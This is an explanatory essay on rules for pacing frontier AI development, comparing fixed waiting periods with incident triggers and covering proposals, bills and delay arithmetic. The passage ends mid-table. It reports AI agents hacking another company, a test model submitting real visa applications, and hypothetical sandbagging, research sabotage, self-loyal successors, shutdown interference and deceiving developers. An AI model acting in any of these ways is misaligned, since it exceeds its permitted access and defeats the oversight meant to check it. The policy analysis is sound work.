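# Fixed schedules and incident triggers in rules for pacing AI development

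## What a pacing rule is and what can set it off

A pacing rule limits how fast companies may develop, improve or deploy frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). It might cap the computing power used for training, or bar a finished model from certain kinds of work for some months. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of draft proposals from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as a government influencing when AIs above a stated level of capability come into existence on its territory. A pause is the extreme case, in which the permitted speed is zero for a time.

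Supporters of a permanent ban differ from supporters of pacing because they object to where AI development is heading as well as to its speed. The best-known call in that direction is the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, from the Future of Life Institute, which also published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The statement's 134,015 signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only after scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. Pacing is milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the companies that such a rule would bind, wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and he expected progress to go on seeming fast.

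Amodei thinks the case for slowing AI development failed in 2023 because there was no good use for the extra time. In his view, models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little about danger by studying them. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes that one or two more years of this research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

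The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, considers policymakers poorly equipped to measure or forecast how fast AI is changing. It wants Congress to give the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at least $84 million a year. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whose statement appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wants democratic processes rather than individual companies to decide the pace of AI development. He points out that voters cannot decide anything about training runs they know nothing about.

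Advocates of pacing admit that delay has downsides. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Others doubt that a slowdown can happen. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American in June 2026 that there was "zero chance" of one, even leaving China aside, because Elon Musk would never slow down.

### Why speed became the issue

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. For most of AI's history, people did every step of that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into its codebase by May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. Anthropic also tests each new model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible. The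 average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up.

Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, showed models the work up to that point, and had another model judge whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The judge rated the model's step better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. The sample favors the models because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had been poor, but the rise between the two dates does not depend on that. Anthropic concluded that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

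A company can produce more code and run experiments faster without its models improving any faster. In August 2026, IFP found mixed evidence on whether models were improving faster. Anthropic's benchmarking showed a steeper trend since its Mythos models, while the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up. A month later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and that the main cause was AI's growing role in building AI.

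Whether a restriction comes in time depends on two intervals. Lead time is the time between the first usable warning and the point after which a restriction no longer prevents the harm. Response time is the time needed to notice the warning, decide on a restriction and put it into force. If response time is longer than lead time, the restriction comes too late. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks models can reliably finish now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. If a government needs a year to respond, models would by then handle tasks 8 times as long as when the warning came, compared with about 3.3 times (2 to the power 12/7) at the old rate.

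### The four parts of a pacing rule

Every pacing rule has to settle what it restricts, what starts or changes the restriction, who decides, and what ends it.

The AI Futures Project's proposals illustrate the range of what a pacing rule can require. A government could make companies spend all their computing power on serving customers, which amounts to a pause on new training. It could require them to spend 70% of it on customers and 25% on safety research that they must publish. It could bar them from using their newest models for AI research. Or it could let companies choose their methods but cap the risk, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors.

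The second part is where the designs in dispute differ most visibly. A calendar rule is a pacing rule whose restrictions start, change or end after a set time, whatever has happened meanwhile. An incident trigger is a condition that changes the restrictions when a harmful event occurs, or a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. An indicator trigger changes them when a measured quantity, such as a capability score or a risk estimate, crosses a threshold. Take a limit on using new models for AI research, the work that drives recursive self-improvement. A legislature could write it in any of these ways:

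- A company may not use a new frontier model for AI research until 90 days after it has finished training the model.
- A company that has had a reportable breach, such as a model escaping from its test environment, may not use new frontier models for AI research until a regulator accepts its account of the cause.
- A company may not use for AI research any model that scores above a stated level on an agreed test of capability.

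The first version sets a waiting period, a fixed time (here 90 days) that must pass after a company trains a model before anyone may use it for a stated purpose. An inspector needs little more than the date training ended to check compliance, but a harmless model must wait as long as a dangerous one. The second version takes effect only after something has gone wrong and somebody has reported it. The third can take effect before any accident, provided that the test measures the right thing and the company has not arranged for its model to do badly on it. The example resembles a real proposal from the AI Futures Project, which offers the same limit in two forms. One allows only models trained at least nine months ago, and the other allows only models below a set score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance. The project calls the score-based form more complicated.

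Who decides depends partly on how much the drafters leave open. A standby authority is a legal power that a legislature grants in advance for use once stated conditions are met. An official may then still have to choose whether and how to use it. A pre-committed response is an action fixed in advance that follows once a trigger is met, so the only remaining dispute is whether it was met.

A sunset clause ends a restriction on a set date unless somebody renews it. An exit condition is a requirement that must be met before a restriction is relaxed, such as an agreed proof that a model's safeguards work. If a rule takes effect only once a condition is met, drafters can prevent indefinite delay by adding a long-stop date, when the rule takes effect even if the condition has not been met.

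People who disagree about pacing often agree on the first part of a rule. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate in which all the participants thought AI was dangerous, and there was some agreement on what a successful pause would cover. Governments would ban models above a certain size, such as those trained with more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-4, and would enforce the ban by tracking advanced chips. The participants disagreed about whether a pause could work and would do good, and then about when to begin it (the second part of a rule) and when to lift it (the fourth). The third part becomes contentious too, because a rule that depends on a condition rather than a date needs someone to judge whether the condition has been met.

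### From the pause letter to the bills of late 2026

The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March 2023. The signers, 31,810 by the institute's count, called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They wanted companies and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. The letter set a minimum length for the pause, but its reasoning was based on a condition rather than a period of time. The signers argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive. The letter gave no way to tell whether developers had reached that confidence after six months.

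Later that year the organisers of the debate could find nobody to defend the six-month version, even though many of the participants had signed the letter. Most people thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway. Chips would also keep improving during a pause, so progress might jump when work resumed, and rivals who had not paused would have caught up. Some participants preferred to delay the pause until just before dangerous AI arrived, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study, and to make it nearly as long as the lead over the nearest rival. Astral Codex Ten notes the problem that nobody may know when that moment has come or how long the lead is. David Manheim proposed a pause with an exit condition, the creation of a regulator. Matthew Barnett replied to pause advocates in general that temporary moratoria tend to become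 permanent, and Nora Belrose expected the decision to lift a pause to become a culture war with little connection to the state of safety research.

"Pacing" became the common term in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, days after news that AI agents from OpenAI had broken into another company's systems, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers on the first day, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signers a day later, and IFP counted over 1,300 in August. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. According to a tally that Mowshowitz reprints, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

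They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that society may need the option to buy time, and that competition stops any single company or country from doing so alone. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who fears human extinction from AI, accused the signers of soft-pedalling. Mowshowitz thought the letter was deliberately vague, and rightly so, because people could sign without agreeing on whether it was time to slow down. The drawback was that the letter contained no date, trigger or exit condition.

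Others began to fill these in within days. The AI Futures Project published its options the following week. IFP complained that "pacing" could mean almost anything and suggested an if-then version, in which analysts set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. Once a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. Progress under such a scheme could still be much faster than in 2026. Amodei's September essay added a sequence that starts with placing outside evaluators in each company, then moves to coordination among democracies, and finally to worldwide coordination.

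By the end of November, the proposals included specific numbers, and most combined several designs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He would start with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities and which an agency could lengthen. This rule combines a clock, an indicator and a standby power. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the waiting period on behalf of the AI Futures Project but wanted a longer one. The two differ far more about how pacing should begin and end. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal, aiming to hold back the most dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely.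 Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

On 19 November, three members of the House announced the outline of a bipartisan bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, followed in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the first bill to tackle pacing directly, because CAISI could require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. Two other bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would also let the government block dangerous models.

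None of the three was law, and at the start of December 2026 the United States had no binding law that limited the pace of AI development. Several states had frontier AI safety laws. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three of them described that summer's incidents as a warning shot. The federal government relied on companies to regulate themselves under an accord that six of them had signed in September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a four-point plan built on audits and internal controls. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges stayed voluntary and the auditors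 had no deadline for finishing.

Officials had nonetheless held models back that year by other means. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials found that the model had capabilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. In effect, officials were applying an indicator trigger case by case, without a pacing law.

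## The case for fixed schedules

A fixed schedule applies without anyone having to notice what a model can do or decide that it matters. Both steps were necessary before US officials could hold back models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Under a 90-day wait, a company that finishes training a model on 1 March may not use it for AI research until 30 May, regardless of how the model behaves or who is in office.

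Supporters of fixed schedules care most about timing. A rule that waits for an accident is useless if the accident could be irreversible, and the AI Futures Project rejects after-the-fact assessment for this reason. Its members also see a risk in waiting to slow down until AI reaches some milestone, such as fully automating software engineering. The government might change its mind before then, or AI might pass more dangerous milestones while people are still arguing about whether it has reached this one.

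Amodei moved towards this position during 2026. In June he wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on policies that keep options open or prepare for a fast reaction later, and that these policies were not enough. By September he wanted companies to slow their capability gains to give risk prevention time to keep up.

A fixed date also avoids disputes over whether an event counts as an incident, which can last for years. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's plan for a federal law, notes that Congress passed a cyber incident reporting act in 2022. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Khan thinks the phrase "critical safety incident" could cause the same problem in AI law. A waiting period does need a definition of the models it covers, but legislators can settle that before any incident,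 when no company is defending its conduct.

A company that knows how long it must wait can also plan safety tests and customer releases around the wait, which it cannot do with a restriction that an incident could trigger at any time. Fixed dates also leave officials less room for favoritism, for the same reasons that a limit on computing power does. The AI Futures Project argues that such a limit applies to every frontier company equally, so a government cannot easily use it to punish a company it dislikes. A company could still bribe an official to overlook a violation, but outsiders could catch that more easily than they could prove bias in someone's judgment about risk.

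The drafters of any fixed rule must choose its numbers before they know what will be needed, but an economic model offers some reassurance. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, simulates a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimize the risk of catastrophe while limiting what customers lose and how long any capability can be delayed. Among the constant-share rules that Gan tested, committing before anyone knew how the safety technology would turn out made the results only slightly worse, unless safety work also advanced capability. That exception may be the usual case, since the AI Futures Project expects most research to combine safety and capability work. Gan's results also support waiting periods only by analogy, because the rules fix shares of computing power rather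 than dates.

### The waiting periods on offer

Amodei bases his proposed law on the observation that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, and that successor the next, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full" recursive self-improvement and thinks no company should do it. To draw a line between the two, he proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. Häggström (2026) reprints the wording in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

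As worded, the ban does not cover models that are only slightly better than their predecessors, and it restricts only one use of the models it does cover. A company could presumably still sell access to a new model during the wait, or use it to look for security holes.

Anthropic adopted a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work then (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

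Constantin also reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Pretraining for its next models moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, says the main reasons were to secure the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a minimum, since Anthropic will extend the delay if it judges its own progress unsatisfactory by January.

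The AI Futures Project's rule is much stricter. It allows only models trained at least nine months earlier to do AI research or assist with it. The lag is three times Amodei's upper figure, and the rule covers every model rather than just the substantially better ones. The project would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop the exemptions if companies could exploit them.

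According to the project, a lag has advantages besides the extra time it provides. Any model able to sabotage research, or to make the next model loyal to itself, would get the chance later. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them internally for AI research, so society would see new capabilities earlier in the process than it does now. The rule would also have little effect if AI research did not speed up much, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid have less reason to oppose it.

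Drafters also have to decide when the waiting period starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), proposes starting it when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Until the period ended, the developer could use that version only for safety testing and further training. The period would initially last 10 days and might later rise to 90. An auditor could release one named version early in an emergency, for example if a harmful model were already causing damage and the new version could counter it. A higher body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

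The same design closes a loophole in the phrase "significantly greater capabilities". Otherwise, a company could release ten small improvements, none significant by itself, and never have to wait. Under annawang's rule, each new model is compared with the last one to complete its wait, so small improvements add up until they trigger another wait.

Under all of these rules, an auditor can easily confirm when training ended or when the developer filed a hash. It is harder to find out what the company did with the model afterwards, because somebody must examine the model's activity and decide whether it counts as AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a delay to internal use needs audited reports on how a company allocates its computing power. Otherwise the company could do the forbidden work on machines that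 nobody monitors. Inspectors enforcing a waiting period do not have to judge how dangerous a model is, but they still need wide access to the company.

### How much time a wait buys

Suppose that each model helps to build the next. Let n be the number of generations before AI reaches some dangerous level, g the months that each generation takes, and w the months of waiting after each one. Part of each wait costs the company no time, because it overlaps with work that would have happened anyway. The company may have planned two weeks of tests before using the model, or it may continue its research with the previous model. If s is the share of the wait that overlaps in this way, the whole chain takes

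n(g + w(1 − s))

months, of which the waits account for nw(1 − s).

Take six generations of four months (120 days) each. Without waits they last 720 days. If nothing overlaps, so that s is 0, a 14-day wait stretches the chain to 804 days and a 90-day wait stretches it to 1,260. If half of each wait overlaps, the totals fall to 762 and 990. The days added over six generations are as follows:

| Length of wait | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.65 | s = 0.9 |
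|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 | 42 | 29 | 8 |
| 60 days | 360 | 180 | 126 | 36 |
| 90 days | 540 | 270 | 189 | 54 |

If the same share of each wait overlaps with work the company would do anyway, the 90-day wait adds about 6.4 times as much delay as the 14-day wait. But the shares can differ. If a company already spends 14 days testing each model before using it in research, a 14-day wait adds no delay, while a 90-day wait adds 76 days per generation, or 456 days over six generations.

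A waiting period matters more when generations are short. With four-month generations and no overlap, a 14-day wait lengthens the chain of generations by 12%. If AI research sped up until a generation took 30 days, the same wait would lengthen the chain by 47%, and a 90-day wait would make it four times as long. A waiting period can therefore slow recursive self-improvement in particular. Amodei compares it to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from growing out of control.

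Estimates from a more detailed model suggest that the overlap is large. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might accelerate. It estimates that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. Gould and Bostock attribute this to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If there are six generations, the 60-day result corresponds to an s of 0.65 and the 14-day result to 0.56.

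Lifland reports similar figures. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The later milestone is delayed more because more waits have accumulated by then. These estimates also come from the AI Futures Project's modeling, so they don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's. Lifland stresses the wide uncertainty, and his figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. A law limited to significantly better models would probably cause shorter delays.

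Overlap matters even more for the postponed pretraining. In Lifland's modeling, a six-week delay to a pretraining run pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. In the formula, with one generation and a 42-day wait, this means about 94% of the wait overlaps with other progress. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the wait, and they can start the run in January with better methods than they had in November. Six weeks is a lot of time in a commercial race, as Amodei says, but the delay does little to slow AI development as a whole. Anthropic's stated aims of tighter security and better alignment depend on what its staff get done by January.

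Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop building such systems altogether, finds the 14-day promise grossly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of no return, and that no progress happens during the waits. Under these assumptions, the promise delays the point of no return by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He regards both assumptions as generous, and the second clearly is, because it sets s at 0. With the overlap that Gould and Bostock's model implies, the delay is about five weeks. Both figures would halve if there were three generations instead of six.

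His arithmetic also poses a problem for the longer wait that Amodei wants in law. Amodei hoped that pacing would give safety research an extra year or two. Over six generations, a 90-day wait adds a year only if less than a third of it overlaps with other work. If 65% overlaps, the wait would have to last about 174 days. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not add a year.

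Häggström's objection therefore succeeds on the amount of time gained. But a legislature can choose a much larger w, such as the AI Futures Project's nine months, so the objection does not count against waiting periods in general. (The formula fits the nine-month rule badly. A company that finished a new model every four months would always have two or three that it could not yet use for research, and would keep working with an older one.) A short wait also has benefits unrelated to total delay. Lifland calls Anthropic's 14 days "non-negligible" and values the practice it gives in running such a scheme. If the company spends the fortnight testing, it may also discover that a model is untrustworthy before the model helps to build its successor, and this benefit does not shrink when s is high.

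Häggström's more basic objection is that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait until its competitors must do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any delay it can get. Whether readers agree will depend mostly on how likely they think that outcome is and what they expect competitors to do during the delay.

Other fixed rules may gain more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping capability research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of self-improvement by about a year. They expect even this to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable. Lifland and a co-author, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate such caps as about as good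 as deployment lags or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more effect in the long run.

### When the clock runs out

A 90-day rule can set a minimum wait before a company may use a model, or a deadline for a government reviewer to finish testing it. The effect of a review deadline depends on what happens if the reviewer is late.

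In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that CAISI, the federal testing body, be required to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, within a period set by statute. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it failed to finish in time because it lacked staff, hardware or capacity, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded.

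Khan calls this automatic permission the weak point of the plan. Suppose five companies each finish three frontier models a year and CAISI can evaluate 12. Three models would then be released without a completed evaluation, and that number would rise whenever the agency lost staff or companies sped up. A developer would also have little reason to help a slow reviewer, since delay would let it release its model without a completed evaluation. Companies could still face liability for severe harm, but as Khan notes, liability does not undo a catastrophe.

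The opposite default keeps the model on hold until the reviewer finishes. In the same example, three models a year would join a queue that would grow for as long as the agency stayed too small. Officials could also hold a model indefinitely without having to justify a refusal. OpenAI's default prevents that, and Khan accepts that stopping a single government censor from blocking a company's release is a legitimate aim. Khan instead proposes a time-limited extension. If a reviewer needed 120 days and the deadline fell on day 90, one 30-day extension would let it finish, and the developer would still know the latest possible release date.

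Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government would be able to block models that failed, or reverse their release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft. This would give the reviewer power over models it has tested, but a statute would need a separate rule for models it has not yet tested.

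The only federal schedule in effect in 2026 was voluntary. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, Executive Order 14409 asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. The 30 days are a maximum, and a developer that declines the request breaks no rule. As of mid-October, the administration had not published its testing framework, and it was unclear which models the framework covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Companies cannot plan around the period if they do not know whether it applies to them, which removes one of the main attractions of a fixed period.

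The default under a plain waiting period is the same as OpenAI's. The company may use the model on day 91, even if nobody tested it during the previous 90 days. Annawang's version at least allows only safety testing during the wait. Amodei's would let an agency lengthen the wait, and he separately wants the government to be able to block internal training and use of models that pose an unacceptable risk.

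### A date carries no information about danger

The main objection to calendar rules follows from their simplicity. A model does not become safe just because 90 days have passed, and a restriction can begin years before it is useful or end a week before it is needed.

The AI Futures Project favors fixed limits, but it takes seriously the problem of starting too early. Under a constant cap on research computing, most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak. The project would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AIs could help with safety research. It makes the same criticism of rules that keep research models behind the frontier, though it expects a nine-month lag to slow progress at high capability levels more than its compute minimums would. In August, some of its team thought that beginning aggressive pacing at once was clearly good,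 while others thought it neutral or only weakly good. All favored starting with moderate pacing so that institutions could learn how to do it.

Ending too soon is the more frightening failure. If testers catch a model on day 89 trying to make its successor loyal to itself rather than to people, a calendar rule still lets the company put that model to work two days later. The AI Futures Project writes that slowing down probably helps in such a case, but that the company really needs to withdraw the model until it has a fix.

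A single long pause also creates a problem when it ends. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume it from a worse position, and prefers pacing because it lets society choose a speed. Giving each model its own waiting period largely avoids this problem, because the restrictions don't all end on the same day.

Defenders of fixed schedules reply that legislators can revise the length. Annawang expects the wait to grow because more capable models have faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many copies work together, when a task runs for a long time or when a model has a memory. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the period, and his proposal doesn't mention letting it shorten the period. Companies would therefore gain nothing by pressing the agency for a shorter wait, and if the agency did nothing,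 the original 60 or 90 days would still apply. A legislature could still shorten the period, let it lapse through a sunset clause, or postpone its start, as the EU did with parts of its AI Act.

To justify a wait longer than the statutory minimum, however, the agency needs evidence that a model is dangerous or that testers need more time, and the company can contest that evidence much more easily than the date on which training ended. The simplicity that supporters value therefore applies only to the minimum. An agency that wants to go beyond it has to make the judgments about danger that the date was meant to avoid.

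## The case for tightening after incidents

An agency that wants to restrict a model beyond a fixed minimum has to show that the model is dangerous, and an incident can provide that evidence. Supporters of incident triggers would not slow development until a harmful event or near miss occurs, and would then restrict whatever the event showed to be dangerous.

An incident trigger delays no models unless an incident occurs, while a fixed waiting period delays harmless models along with dangerous ones. Companies would still have to keep logs, file reports and maintain a working off switch, but that need not delay a model by months. People who think the dangers are exaggerated have less reason to oppose such a rule, since they expect it will never be triggered.

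Incidents also reveal dangers that nobody thought to list. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. The company was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. A legislator drafting rules in advance would probably not have foreseen that failure, but a regulator who knows about it can require a specific safeguard, such as blocking models from live government websites during tests.

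The third argument concerns political will. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) reports that many researchers expect strict and costly measures to become politically possible only after harmful incidents or near misses. Campaigners acted on that expectation in 2026. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who wants the government to be able to shut down dangerous AI systems, said in August that continuing hacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass his bill that year (Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other groups in telling Senate leaders that the summer's incidents made binding federal standards necessary.

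*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll taken after those incidents, in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause. But polls in 2023 had found about as much support for a pause, so the incidents may have made the issue more urgent without increasing support for a pause much.

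### How events open a window

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on interviews about US health care and transportation policy to offer an explanation of why events matter. According to *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019), Kingdon divided policymaking into three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that people want government to fix. The policy stream contains the available proposals, and the politics stream is the political climate, which may or may not favor those proposals. A window of opportunity opens when somebody can join all three streams.

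For pacing, the danger from AI systems that do AI research belongs to the problem stream, a draft law with a 90-day waiting period to the policy stream, and a Congress willing to pass it to the politics stream. An accident draws attention to the problem and may make Congress more willing to act, but the law still has to be drafted separately.

Kingdon thought a window could open when a measure such as the unemployment rate changed, or when a sudden event forced an issue onto the agenda. He found that numbers were often not enough, and that problems "need a little push to get the attention of people" in government. He called whatever provides the push a focusing event, and used the term for disasters, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences.

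Thomas Birkland narrowed the idea of a focusing event so that researchers could test it. His "potential focusing event" is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell until afterwards how much it will change the agenda, and he looks for effects over the following two years. Drafters of an incident trigger therefore need to define it by features that an official can check within days, such as deaths, financial losses or a model's interference with a shutdown command, rather than by political impact.

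In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. By his account, the visible damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress, while the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less concrete results in an already polarized debate. In his 2019 paper, he is more cautious about events in general, writing that they can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but are not guaranteed to change policy.

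An incident may not change companies' behavior either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to model a race to build artificial general intelligence. In a simplified version of its argument, a company gains W if it launches first and nothing if it comes second. A disaster has probability p whoever launches, and would cause the company a loss of D. Launching first is then worth W − pD and coming second is worth −pD, so the difference is W however large D is. An accident that raises the company's estimate of D therefore gives it no reason to stop racing. If it believes its own system is safer than its rival's, a higher D gives it a reason to go faster. In the model, an incident slows the race only if it leads to measures, such as liability, that change what companies gain by launching. Supporters of incident triggers can use this result to argue for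 a binding response rather than voluntary restraint.

### Preparing before the event

Windows of opportunity are often fleeting, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis note, so a proposal has to be ready before the event. Kingdon, quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, wrote that successful advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Policymakers' attention often moves elsewhere before anyone can develop a workable solution from scratch. Birkland describes opponents of a new rule taking advantage of this by slowing the process until the alarm has faded and people have begun to notice what the rule would cost.

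Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends preparing off-the-shelf agreements for AI. Negotiators would settle the main obligations in advance and leave other parts modular, so that governments could fit them to the crisis that occurs. Its example comes from environmental diplomacy, where a US-led draft for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

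Lieu's bill was also drafted early. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a print date of 13 July. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Lieu introduced the bill two days later with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, Hugging Face had reported the break-in about a week before OpenAI did, so the sponsors had a text at about the time the news first broke. Three months later, Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, called Congress unprepared and wanted a bipartisan commission to define solutions. Even a fast commission would have to begin without the kind of proposal that Lieu and Moran had already drafted.

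Organizations can also prepare their own responses. Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios, where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if the trigger occurred and they did nothing.

Enacting an incident trigger goes further than keeping a draft bill ready, because the restriction no longer depends on winning a vote during a crisis. But if legislators act only after incidents, they may never pass the trigger. Supporters can answer that a small incident may create enough support to pass a rule for larger ones, especially since the rule places little burden on companies until it is needed.

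### From a report to an industry-wide limit

The mildest response to an incident is a mandatory report. Reporting is a small burden for a company, so legislators could require it after fairly minor events, but existing laws mostly require it only after serious harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined the European Union's AI Act and California's frontier AI law, SB 53. The table compares their reading of those laws with the events that Lieu's bill covers.

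| Law or bill | Harm that counts | Events that count without harm |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage | A model deceiving its developer to get around controls |
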